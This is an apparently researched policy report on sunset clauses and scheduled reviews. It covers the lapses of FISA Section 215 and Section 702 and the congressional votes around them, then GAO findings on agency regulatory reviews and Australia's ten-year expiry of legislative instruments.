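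The NSA stopped using the power months before it was due to expire. The approaching expiry date may have encouraged the agency to stop, just as sunset reviews encouraged changes at some state agencies, but its faulty data would have been reason enough.

The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the call-records power permanent. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, argued that technology and adversaries' habits change, so a tool with little value now might be useful later. This is a reasonable argument for being able to restore a power quickly, but a weaker one for making it permanent, since Congress could have legislated again if the need arose. The government had a better case for the other expiring powers. It had long described them as critical to terrorism investigations, according to *Government FISA Authorities Sunset* (2020), a law firm's newsletter.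 FCW reported that these powers kept strong support in Congress, while leaders of both parties wanted the call-records power to end.

In late 2019 Congress extended all the expiring powers for three months in a stopgap funding bill. The vote was mainly about keeping the government open, but the short extension meant that the Board's report came out before the next deadline. If Congress had passed a standard four-year renewal, it would have settled the question without the report.

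On 11 March 2020 the House voted 278 to 136 to end the call-records power and renew the rest for three years with modest reforms. EFF complained that the House had allowed no committee revision or floor amendments. Senators from both parties wanted a fuller debate, and the powers lapsed on 15 March. The Senate passed an amended bill in May, 80 to 16, but President Trump threatened a veto. On 1 June the House asked for a conference to settle the differences, and the bill went no further. Congress had still not restored the powers when Liu wrote in March 2021.

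The outcome only partly matched the evidence. The Board's findings supported ending the call-records power, and both houses had agreed to end it. Both had also voted by large majorities to keep the rest of Section 215, roving wiretaps and the lone wolf provision, but these lapsed because Congress could not agree on a single text. Legislators had reviewed the evidence, considered refusing renewal and voted to change the terms, but nobody had deliberately decided to end all three powers.

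The lapse was easier to tolerate than the government's warnings suggested. The law reverted to its October 2001 wording, so investigators could still get records from the original four kinds of business. A transition clause also kept the expired powers in force for investigations that began, and possible offences that occurred, before 15 March 2020. Because investigators could still use the powers in these older cases, the lack of an obvious disaster in the following year is weak evidence that the powers were unnecessary.

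## Section 702 surveillance and its lapse in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) expired on 12 June 2026, nearly 18 years after Congress enacted it. Its transition clause was much broader than Section 215's and let surveillance under Section 702 continue for another nine months.

### How the programme works

Under Section 702, US intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The FISA court approves a set of rules, and officials then choose the targets themselves. Ordinary surveillance under FISA requires the government to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

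The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) describes the procedure for Section 702 surveillance. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification listing the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism or foreign governments. They also submit rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected messages. The court's approval lasts up to a year, during which officials can pick a foreigner's phone number or email address and collect the messages sent to or from it. Section 702 surveillance had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, compared with 606 under FISA's individual court orders.

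The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans. But if a target in Istanbul emails someone in Chicago, the agencies collect that email too, which officials call incidental collection. Analysts can later search the stored messages for the person in Chicago, by name, phone number or email address, without a warrant. (The legal category is "US persons", which also covers permanent residents and some organizations.)

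The programme therefore has two deadlines. Congress sets an expiry date for the statute, usually several years away, while the court's approval runs out every year. The court's review has some force. In February 2025 it refused a new certification for intelligence on the drug trade because the rules at the NSA and the CIA left out a stricter legal standard for information about Americans, and it approved the certification in April after the government changed the rules. But the court decides only whether the programme is legal, so it is up to Congress to decide whether the programme is worth having and whether Americans should get more protection than the Constitution requires.

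### The renewals of 2012, 2018 and 2024

Section 702 grew out of a temporary law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Bush administration complained that individual court orders took too many resources and left a gap in its intelligence. Congress responded in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, which lasted 180 days. Section 702 replaced it in July 2008.

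In December 2012 Congress extended Section 702 for five years without changes. Six months later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed the public how the agencies were using it. Like the early renewals of Section 215, this extension came before most people had the evidence to judge it.

The next renewal, in January 2018, did change the rules. The attorney general had to adopt procedures for searches, and agencies had to record every search term that concerned an American. The FBI needed a court order to read the results of some searches in ordinary criminal investigations. Congress also restricted "abouts" collection, the collection of messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from one.

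When Section 702 came up for renewal again at the end of 2023, there was far more evidence of misuse. According to Locke Step's opinion essay *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a surveillance court opinion written in April 2022 and published a year later counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during racial justice protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

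Congress first postponed the decision by putting a four-month extension in the annual defence bill. In April 2024 a House amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches for information about Americans failed on a tie of 212 to 212, which *FBI Section 702 query violations* describes as failing "by a single vote".

Congress chose internal controls instead. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) counts 56 changes in the act that renewed Section 702 that month. FBI staff must now record their reason for searching for an American and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer, except in emergencies. Searches for politicians or journalists need approval from the FBI's deputy director. The act also generally bans searches that look only for evidence of a crime, and it ended "abouts" collection.

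The same act also widened the programme by letting the government collect intelligence on the international drug trade, demand help from more kinds of company, and use the data to vet foreigners travelling to the United States. A renewal that changes the terms is probably more than a formality, but the changes may expand a power as well as restrain it.

### What the search counts show

In 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years, after earlier terms of five and almost six years. The official counts were the main public evidence of whether the new controls had worked.

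| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI search terms for Americans (years run from December to November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms for Americans at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Foreign targets (estimated) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |

The FBI's total was 119,383 in 2022 and had fallen by 94 per cent by 2025, as the government leaflet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* notes. But more than half of that fall came before December 2023, before the 2024 act. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence notes that the act partly wrote into law what the FBI was already doing. The FBI may have tightened its rules with the renewal in mind, like the state agencies that "cleaned shop" before a sunset review, although the court's criticism gave it another reason.

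The size of the change also depends on the baseline year. The FBI's 2025 total was 34 per cent higher than its 2024 total, an increase the Office calls slight.

These totals count search terms, not searches. An email address that FBI staff use 100 times counts once, while a batch of 50 terms counts as 50 even if only one of them concerns an American. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the true number might be much higher.

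The FBI's search counts also don't measure how many Americans' messages the agencies collect, so anyone who looked only at those counts would think the problem had almost gone away. The number of foreign targets rose by 30 per cent in two years, so the agencies probably now hold more of Americans' messages too, but critics have long complained about the lack of data on this.

The figures also arrived late. The first full year of FBI data under the 2024 rules ended in November 2025, but the Office did not publish it until April 2026, the month Section 702 was due to expire.

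### Should searches for Americans need a warrant?

Few people in this debate want to stop collecting foreigners' messages. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that US officials say Section 702 has helped disrupt potential terrorist attacks, given them insight into ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure, and contributed to the 2022 drone strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri. The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). This figure shows how widely analysts use the material, but not how much of it they could have learned in other ways.

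The dispute is about searching the collected messages for Americans. Supporters of the current rules argue that the government may search messages it has already collected lawfully. *Section 702*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to an FBI agent getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority without a warrant. The comparison is imperfect because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government. But the surveillance court has held four times that an FBI search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

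Other judges disagree. A federal appeals court ruled that a search of the stored messages must be reasonable in its own right, and in February 2025 a district judge in the same case held that such a search normally requires a warrant. She still admitted the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), her court was the first to require a warrant. By March 2026 the case was back before the appeals court.

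Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, objected to a warrant requirement because, he said, agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. If so, the requirement would prevent many searches, not just delay them. Critics see that as the purpose of a warrant, since they do not want officials reading an American's private messages on weak evidence.

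Another concern is the court's workload. In 2025 the court issued fewer than 350 individual FISA orders, while the FBI used 7,413 search terms for Americans. Requiring a warrant for every term would multiply the court's work by more than 20. But one person can account for many terms. If each person accounted for ten, as in an example from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, about 740 people would need warrants. Requiring a warrant only for *reading* the results would mean fewer warrants still, because some searches find nothing.

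About a tenth of the terms were used in searches meant to protect the American concerned, for instance from hackers. The FBI would struggle to show probable cause against a victim, so a workable warrant rule would need an exception for these searches. About half of the terms concerned people the FBI was already investigating, and it might more often have enough evidence for a warrant in those cases.

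The fall in searches has weakened the arguments both for and against requiring warrants. When the FBI used 119,383 search terms a year, warrants would have been much harder to manage, but there was also more misuse for them to prevent.

Locke Step also argues that a warrant application leaves a sworn document that somebody can check later, which matters for any kind of review. An inspector general was able to find 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign, because there were applications to read. Since 2024 FBI staff have had to write down their reasons for searching for an American, which helps, but they do not have to convince anyone outside the FBI.

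### The votes of 2026

In early 2026 President Trump asked Congress to renew Section 702 without changes, and members of both parties objected, as the Brennan Center reported. Neither a five-year renewal nor an 18-month renewal passed. Congress instead extended the expiry date by 10 days, from 20 April to 30 April.

On 29 April the House voted by 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 for three years. Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* lists the bill's main changes. The bill would have required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review every FBI search for an American each month, allowed criminal penalties for people who knowingly broke the search rules, and kept approval of searches inside the FBI but moved it from supervisors to lawyers.

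The House bill also banned the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from issuing a digital currency, a measure unrelated to foreign surveillance. A second extension, of about 45 days, gave the Senate until 12 June to act. On 5 June senators voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. The totals don't show how many senators objected to the surveillance terms and how many to the currency ban.

Another dispute was over Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support any extension unless Trump withdrew the choice.

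On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against a three-week extension that would have made no changes to the law. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, points out in a fact sheet that 147 House Democrats had voted for renewal two years earlier.

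The extension would have passed by 217 to 199 if the 19 Republicans had supported it, and it would also have passed with a dozen more Democratic votes. It failed because both groups opposed it, for largely different reasons. Thomas Massie, one of the Republicans, objected to searches without a warrant, while the Democratic leaders' stated condition was that Trump drop Pulte.

The Pulte dispute had more to do with Section 702 than the currency ban did. Pulte had used his housing post to help start doubtful fraud investigations of people Trump saw as adversaries. Americans' protection under Section 702 depends heavily on executive branch officials policing one another, so it matters who those officials are. Still, the expiry date gave Democrats a way to contest an appointment, and they did so by opposing an extension that many of them might otherwise have supported.

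Hours after the vote, Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as the permanent director. House members left for recess, and Section 702 expired the next day.

### Why collection continued

Under the transition clause, any order or directive already issued under Section 702 stays in force until its own expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The surveillance court had approved that year's certification on 17 March, so collection could continue until 17 March 2027.

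Members of Congress were not sure of this when they voted. Himes told Roll Call that no court had tested the idea. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chair, worried that phone and internet companies would lose their legal protection for helping the government. The Congressional Research Service largely answered both concerns ten days after the lapse. The clause keeps the companies' protection in force, and the court can still punish a company that refuses to comply. In 2008 the same court ruled that, under a similar clause in the expired Protect America Act, directives issued before the expiry were still binding.

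In November Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case companies began to refuse to cooperate. His testimony suggests that the transition clause worked but, as with Section 215, it is not evidence that the country could do without the power.

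The loss would come in March 2027, when the agencies would generally have to go back to individual court orders. They had only 606 targets under such orders in 2025, so they could hardly move 349,823 people to that procedure.

Surveillance can continue for up to a year after the statute expires, depending on when the court last approved a certification. In 2026 the court did so 34 days before the original expiry date. The timing was probably routine, since the court had approved the previous certification on 18 March 2025. But a government that wanted to weaken the effect of an expiry date could arrange to get a new certification approved just before it.

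A long transition makes it easier to refuse a renewal, because legislators can vote no without immediately stopping the surveillance. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, guessed on the day of the vote that the programme would continue. But a long transition also reduces the pressure on the programme's supporters to accept changes. The Senate passed a reform bill the day after Section 215 lapsed in 2015, whereas Congress had not restored Section 702 by early December 2026, almost six months after it expired. The comparison is rough, because the 2015 bill had been only three votes short before the lapse.

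Expiry might also push surveillance outside the statute, because an expiry date restrains the government only if the government accepts that it needs the expired law. Six days before the lapse, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged him to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", to authorize surveillance to fill the gap. The president would then rely on powers he claims for himself, as President Bush did after 2001, perhaps without the court's yearly review.

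### Short extensions and a secret ruling

A short extension is most useful when something that legislators need will arrive before the new date. The three-month extension of Section 215 in late 2019 was useful in this way, because an independent report on the phone records programme came out before it ended. In 2026 the most important missing document was the surveillance court's opinion of 17 March.

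Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff have said that the opinion concerns how analysts can read Americans' messages without a warrant, according to Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*. The opinion reportedly deals with filters, which narrow a set of stored messages to those involving a chosen person. If officials do not treat filtering as a search, they can find an American's messages without the approval a search requires, and the official search totals will not include the filtering.

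On 30 April Wyden entered into the Senate record a letter from the committee's leaders, Cotton and the Democrat Mark Warner, asking the government to publish the opinion within 15 days. Publication by then would have left four weeks for public debate before 12 June. But the government did not publish it, so the 45-day extension gave more time for debate without the evidence that would have made that time most useful.

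The 2024 act gave the government 180 days to review important rulings for release. For this opinion the deadline was 13 September, three months after the law expired, so the government could have met it and still published the opinion too late for the votes in Congress. Macon reported in November that the opinion was still secret. The court approved the main certifications in March in both 2025 and 2026, so an October expiry date would have given legislators a better chance of reading the latest ruling than an April one.

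### The defence bill

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress, but the old Congress could still pass laws until the end of the year. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters of Section 702 wanted to use those weeks to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA asked Congress to act by 9 December.

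The practical argument for this plan was that time was short. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the Senate did not have two weeks to spend on Section 702 alone. Warner thought Section 702 could be renewed that year only as part of a larger bill. Himes gave a more political reason, urging Republicans to act before January because the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* treats his remark as an argument for waiting.

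Attaching a renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass makes an expiry date much less useful. Legislators can then refuse the renewal only by voting against the whole bill, and they may get no separate vote on a warrant requirement. More than two dozen advocacy groups opposed the plan in a letter of 12 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Wyden opposed renewing Section 702 before January without major reforms, and told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

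The House bill would have kept Section 702 in force until 30 April 2029, but the Congress elected in November 2026 will sit only until January 2029. If the previous Congress passed a renewal of that length, the new one could still amend the law but would face no deadline for deciding whether to keep it.

Some senior Democrats also opposed the plan. Dick Durbin, the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that a renewal could pass in 2026, and the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee did not want one in the defence bill, according to Banner and Backbone.

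The question was still open in early December. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that leaders of both parties were considering whether to combine the defence bill with a government funding bill. Existing funding ran only until 11 December, and The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that negotiators were discussing an extension into late March. If they agreed on that date, Congress would be negotiating its next funding bill when the surveillance court's approval ran out on 17 March 2027, and supporters of Section 702 would have another bill to attach it to.

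## Scheduled reviews of regulations, with and without expiry

Section 702 drew public votes and months of argument because it was about to lapse. US agencies must also review many of their own regulations on a schedule, but missing a deadline usually changes nothing, and few people outside the agency notice.

### Section 610: a deadline without an expiry

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 covers rules with a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses and other small entities. Within ten years of issuing such a rule, the agency has to review it and decide whether to keep, amend or repeal it, with the aim of reducing the burden on those small entities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has studied these reviews several times. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) lists the five factors that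 an agency must consider:

- whether the rule is still needed;
- complaints and comments from the public;
- how complex the rule is;
- whether it overlaps or conflicts with other federal rules and, where this is feasible to check, with state and local ones;
- how long ago the agency last evaluated it, or how much technology, the economy and other conditions have changed.

Section 610 is a review clause, so the rule stays in force whether the agency does a thorough review, a poor one or none. The agency has to announce the review and invite comments, but Section 610 does not require it to publish its findings. GAO reported several times before 2007 that agencies were not doing the reviews.

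Agencies also disagreed about when the ten years began. The Department of Transportation could not tell whether to count from when it issued a rule or when it last amended the rule, so it decided to review all its regulations over ten years. It completed 406 reviews under this plan between 2001 and 2006.

### What GAO found in 2007

GAO's 2007 study examined nine agencies that had issued almost 60 per cent of all final federal rules from 2001 to 2006. The agencies reported more than 1,300 reviews in those six years, about three quarters of them at the Departments of Agriculture and Transportation. The total is a poor measure of effort, since one review covered a standard for rearview mirrors and another covered 131 banking regulations.

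GAO divided the reviews into mandatory and discretionary. Mandatory reviews were required by a statute, an executive order or a government directive. Agencies started discretionary reviews themselves, often after a petition, an accident or a change in technology. This division roughly matches the one between scheduled and harm-triggered review, although some mandatory reviews have no fixed date.

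Mandatory reviews most often ended with no change to the rule. The Agricultural Marketing Service, which regulates markets for farm products, completed 11 Section 610 reviews, none of which led to a change. The Section 610 reviews at the Small Business Administration and at the Labor Department's employee benefits office led to no changes either. The Environmental Protection Agency listed 64 proposed or completed changes to existing rules in the government's regulatory agenda of December 2006. It began 63 of them at its own discretion, even though seven statutes required it to review rules.

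Some of the mandatory reviews were formalities. Officials at the Small Business Administration told GAO that they did no further analysis under Section 610 if nobody commented on a rule. In a small sample of reviews that GAO examined more closely, one agency kept its rule because it received no comments, and ignored the other four Section 610 factors. Another agency considered all five and found changes that it would have missed by relying on only one.

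A lack of public comments is weak evidence that a rule works well. Agencies announced most of these reviews in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and in the regulatory agenda. Seven of the 11 outside experts and groups that GAO interviewed thought these were poor ways to reach people. A small manufacturer who doesn't read the *Federal Register* may never learn that an agency is reviewing a rule that causes him problems, so a review that relies on comments will tend to miss those problems.

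A more active review can find a failure that nobody has complained about. In 1988, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a standard for a system that stops a mechanical press from starting until sensors show that the danger area is clear. The agency later discovered that companies had not used the system since then. The standard required an approved outside body to check each installation, and no organization had ever sought approval. A review triggered by accidents could easily miss this kind of failure, because an accident at an ordinary press does not reveal that a safer system was unavailable.

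Agencies blamed poor reviews mainly on a lack of staff and data. Officials at several agencies said they cut reviews first when money ran short. The Mine Safety and Health Administration was looking for a contractor to help it choose rules for review when a series of mining accidents in 2006 led Congress to pass a new safety law. The agency gave up the search and did fewer reviews that year. Responding to the accidents took staff away from reviews that might have caught slower harms.

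The data problem was often the lack of a baseline. Many agencies had not recorded conditions when they issued a rule, so years later they could not measure what it had achieved. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which several people told GAO was good at reviews, avoided this problem by planning a rule's evaluation before issuing the rule.

Some agencies also thought the law had set the wrong interval. The EPA and the Federal Communications Commission had to review some rules every year or two, and said this left too little time to gather data or see the effects of the latest changes. Officials at other agencies said ten years was too long for the rules their industries used most.

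### Why the two kinds of review are hard to compare

An agency usually starts a discretionary review because somebody has already pointed out a problem, so these reviews should lead to more changes than scheduled ones, even if the reviewers are no better. These results therefore don't show that only triggered reviews work.

Suppose an agency has 100 rules, ten of which need changing, and complaints alert it to eight of those ten. It reviews and corrects those eight, so all of its discretionary reviews lead to change. Later, scheduled reviews of all 100 rules find the remaining two. Only 2 per cent of the scheduled reviews lead to change, but without them nobody would have found those two problems.

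The low rate of change doesn't show whether those two changes are worth the staff time. If each review takes 500 hours, the median in the survey of state sunset reviews, the agency spends 25,000 hours on each problem it finds. That time might be well spent if the rule harms millions of people without anyone noticing, and wasted if it only requires an outdated form.

GAO found some direct evidence that agencies had corrected rules before their scheduled reviews. In nine of its 11 reviews, the Agricultural Marketing Service explained that it had already changed the rules "numerous times" in response to industry conditions. These reviews were probably redundant rather than careless, because the Department of Agriculture regularly meets industry committees and boards, which can ask for changes at any time. Scheduled reviews are likely to be more useful where the people a rule harms are scattered,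 unorganized or unaware of the cause.

How agencies report their reviews also distorts the comparison. Agencies told GAO that they often published nothing about a discretionary review that led to no change. If an agency carries out 50 discretionary reviews, changes 20 rules and publishes only those 20 results, an outsider will see only 20 reviews, all of which led to changes. Mandatory reviews that ended without a change were more likely to appear in the public record.

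Executive orders issued in 2011 and 2012 required the agencies under the president's direct control to plan reviews of their existing rules, but let them choose which rules to review. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014) examined the results at 22 agencies, which had completed 246 reviews by the end of August 2013. The agencies changed the text of regulations after 225 of these reviews and took other action, such as revising guidance, after 18. After the remaining three, they decided that no action was needed.

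These reviews were mandatory by GAO's 2007 definition, because a presidential order required them, yet almost all of them led to action. A mandatory review therefore doesn't have to be a formality. The most likely reason for the difference is that agencies could choose rules they already expected to change. The White House budget office had told them to identify "specific reforms" for their plans, so some of the reviews were probably changes that the agencies had already decided to make. GAO also found 44 cases in which agencies amended rules in response to new statutes, and those amendments would presumably have happened without any review programme. But the orders differed from Section 610 in other ways too. For instance, agencies had to report their progress twice a year, which may have encouraged them to finish what they started.

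The 2014 figures also exclude 419 of the 665 reviews that the 22 agencies had planned, because those reviews were not completed. It is hard to know how they would have affected the result. Many may have been heading for a change, since an agency can quickly decide to leave a rule alone but needs months or years to change one. However, agencies could also have abandoned reviews that found nothing worth changing.

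GAO relied on the agencies' own descriptions of the changes and did not check whether the expected benefits occurred, so the changes weren't necessarily improvements. Some were modest, such as letting customs officials publish notices of seized property on a government website instead of in a newspaper. Others were large. The health department, for example, expected to save more than $5 billion over five years by removing or simplifying requirements for hospitals and other care providers. Agencies gave figures for expected savings in only 38 of the 246 cases.

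Several people GAO interviewed in 2007 suggested that agencies should study two to five important rules a year in depth instead of looking briefly at many. This fits the earlier calculation, in which it was worth paying much more for a reliable review. However, agencies may choose rules that have attracted complaints, and so neglect the harms that scheduled reviews are meant to find. Picking some of the rules at random could reduce this danger, and would also give a fairer estimate of how many problems complaints fail to reveal.

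### The banking review that seemed to work

One agency in the 2007 study did get substantial results from a scheduled review. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, attributed four of its nine pending changes to reviews of its rules required by law. Most of its mandatory reviews took place under a 1996 law, EGRPRA, which requires banking regulators to ask the public every ten years which rules are outdated, unnecessary or too burdensome. Like Section 610, it leaves the rules in force if the regulators do nothing.

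According to FDIC officials, these reviews led the agency to make at least four regulatory changes after 2001. The regulators also sent Congress more than 180 proposals to change the law. Some of these contributed to an act that reduced the burden on financial firms in nine areas.

FDIC officials gave senior managers much of the credit for the review's success. The head of another banking regulator led the joint effort, which helped free staff for the work at all the agencies involved. Other reviews had been stopped because many regulations closely follow the wording of a statute, so an agency can't change them by itself. The banking regulators identified these regulations and asked Congress to act. But a review can succeed at cutting rules and still miss harm. Under the 1996 law, regulators ask about burdens on banks, which banks have good reason to describe in detail. A customer harmed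 by a rule that is too weak is much less likely to write in.

The later record is less impressive. GAO's *Bank Regulatory Reviews* (2026) examined two reviews by the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency: the second, which ended in 2017, and the third, which the agencies expected to finish in 2027. For the second review, the agencies held six public meetings and received more than 230 comment letters. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general concluded that the Comptroller's office had complied with the law.

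The review's achievements were much harder to identify. From 2014 to 2023 the three regulators issued 41 final rules that mentioned the 1996 law, but only seven referred to comments from the review. For the other 34, the regulators either gave no explanation of the connection or said the change was in the spirit of the law. Their report to Congress also included actions that had little to do with the review, such as guidance the Comptroller's office issued in July 2014, before the first round of public comments closed.

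GAO found that none of the three regulators had implemented written procedures for deciding which rules were outdated or whether a complaint deserved action. They also had no framework for choosing which rules to analyse further. In 2017 they treated the subjects with the most comments as the most significant. This is a poor way to find slow or scattered harm, because it favors the groups best at organizing letters. The regulators did not carry out cost-benefit analysis as part of the review or assess the combined burden of their rules on banks.

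The regulators said in their defence that they review their rules all the time. If a comment concerns something that staff are already working on, they may add it to the existing project, and nobody can then say how much the comment contributed. This is reasonable, and GAO's figure of seven rules probably understates the review's influence. But it also makes the review's value hard to establish. Six of the eight participating groups that GAO interviewed said that the reviews did not often lead to the removal or modification of unnecessary rules. GAO had also found in 2024 that bank regulators carried out few reviews of how their existing rules had worked.

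Written procedures matter more when reviews are ten years apart, because many of the people who ran the last one will have left. In spring 2026 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC gave GAO draft procedures, but the FDIC planned to finish its version only after the current review had ended. GAO recommended that all three regulators adopt procedures and a way to set priorities, and they neither agreed nor disagreed.

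The two studies may differ partly because GAO measured success differently. In 2007 it relied largely on FDIC officials' accounts of the results and the agency's annual report, while in 2026 it looked for a documented link between comments and later rules. The first review might have looked weaker under the 2026 test, although it did lead to an act of Congress.

### Ten-year expiry in Australia

Australia sets an expiry date for many of its "legislative instruments", the detailed rules that ministers and agencies make under powers granted by Parliament. Under the Legislation Act 2003, these instruments end automatically after ten years unless the government replaces them. The state of Queensland already had a similar system, which Queensland Parliament dates to December 1994.

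The federal system was partly a response to the growing number of rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Review of the Legislative Instruments Act 2003* (2009) cites a count of certain kinds of instrument, which rose from 703 in 1982–83 to 1,645 in 1990–91. Officials can make such rules much faster than Parliament can re-examine them, so a system that relied on someone repealing each outdated rule would probably have fallen further behind.

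The process starts about 18 months before the expiry date, when the attorney-general must give both houses of Parliament a list of the instruments due to end (Federal Register of Legislation, *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*). For instruments due to expire on 1 April 2027, the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) published a list prepared on 29 August 2025. It groups them by responsible department, so each department can see what it has to review.

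The department can let an instrument lapse, or replace it with an identical or improved version. According to Maddocks, an Australian law firm, the official advice is to present a replacement at least 30 sitting days before the old instrument expires. Thirty sitting days can span many months if Parliament is in recess or the government calls an election. If the replacement comes after the old instrument has expired, backdating it can't fully repair the gap.

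To keep a rule, the department must make it again, just as those who want to keep a state agency in Texas have to act. The new version then goes before Parliament, which can reject many kinds of instrument. This gives legislators another chance to object, whereas a Section 610 review can end without any vote in Congress.

The government has several ways to postpone or avoid expiry. The attorney-general can delay it by six or twelve months in limited circumstances, or can give related instruments a common expiry date so that departments can review them together. Migration Alliance's *Legislation (Migration Agents Instruments) Sunset-altering Declaration 2019* (2019) describes one such alignment of rules on migration agents. The common date can be up to five years after the earliest original expiry date, so a rule may last 15 years instead of ten. If ten years were the ideal interval, the cost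 of waiting 15 years would be only about 8 per cent above the minimum under the earlier formula. Reviewing rules that affect one another together could easily be worth that increase.

Exemptions are more worrying because they remove the deadline altogether. The original act allowed only a limited range of exemptions. The government later moved most of the list into a regulation, which at one point exempted seven classes of instrument and almost 100 individual ones. This let ministers use one piece of delegated legislation to protect others from expiry. A Senate committee checks both exemptions and postponements. Parliament of Australia's *Principle (k)* explains that the committee regards expiry as an important opportunity for Parliament to oversee the powers it has delegated.

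Changes proposed in 2012 included staggered expiry dates for older instruments to avoid a large backlog, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's explanatory document for the bill. The bill also allowed the government to repeal instruments up to ten years early if they no longer had any effect. This makes later renewal rates harder to interpret. If the government repeals obsolete rules before they expire, most of the remaining rules will still be in use, so a high renewal rate would not be surprising even if departments reviewed every rule carefully.

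Automatic expiry also does not guarantee a good review. A department can copy the old text into a new instrument with as little thought as a US agency gives a rule that attracts no comments. But the department must still decide to keep the rule, draft a replacement and put it before Parliament, and somebody may notice a problem while doing so.

The system leaves out acts of Parliament, which have no general review procedure after they pass. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2023) warns that without regular reviews, legislators notice bad laws only after something has gone wrong. Its extreme example of an outdated law lasting is the Witchcraft Act of 1735, which Britain did not repeal until the middle of the twentieth century. A department that reviews its rules every ten years may still be unable to fix a problem that comes from the act behind them. The same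 obstacle led the US banking regulators to ask Congress for help.

### Two American attempts to add expiry

US agencies already need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from ten or more people, and that approval expires after three years. EPA officials complained to GAO that getting approval took longer than one of their yearly reviews allowed, so they sometimes had to do without data they needed for it.

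In January 2021, the last month of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that would have added automatic expiry to Section 610. Most of the department's regulations would have expired unless it assessed them on time. If an assessment found a significant effect on many small entities, the department would also have had to review the regulation using factors based on those in Section 610. The deadline was usually ten years, but for older regulations it was five years from the start of the new system.

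The department argued that decades of instructions to review old rules had not worked. After analysing its regulations with software, it reported that 85 per cent of those from before 1990 had never been edited and that almost 300 references to other rules were broken. The broken references are good evidence of neglect, but the lack of editing is weaker evidence because a rule that still works may not need changes.

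Critics objected that the department would have to assess thousands of regulations, which would take staff away from other work during a pandemic. If it fell behind, rules that protected patients or kept food safe could expire by accident. Expiry could also give officials an easy way to get rid of rules they disliked. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons before it repeals a regulation, but under the 2021 rule the department could have let one lapse by failing to assess it.

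A California county and several health and environmental groups sued over the rule in March 2021. The Biden administration postponed it before it took effect and withdrew it in May 2022, citing the burden on the department and the uncertainty for people who relied on its regulations. No regulation expired under the rule, so the episode is better evidence of the objections to mass expiry than of how mass expiry would have worked.

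In April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to add expiry dates to many of their energy regulations, a narrower version of what Idaho does with all its rules. Under the order, existing rules would expire one year after the agency added the date, and new ones within five years. Before a rule expired, the agency would ask for comments on the rule's costs and benefits. It could then extend the rule for up to five years at a time, as often as it wished.

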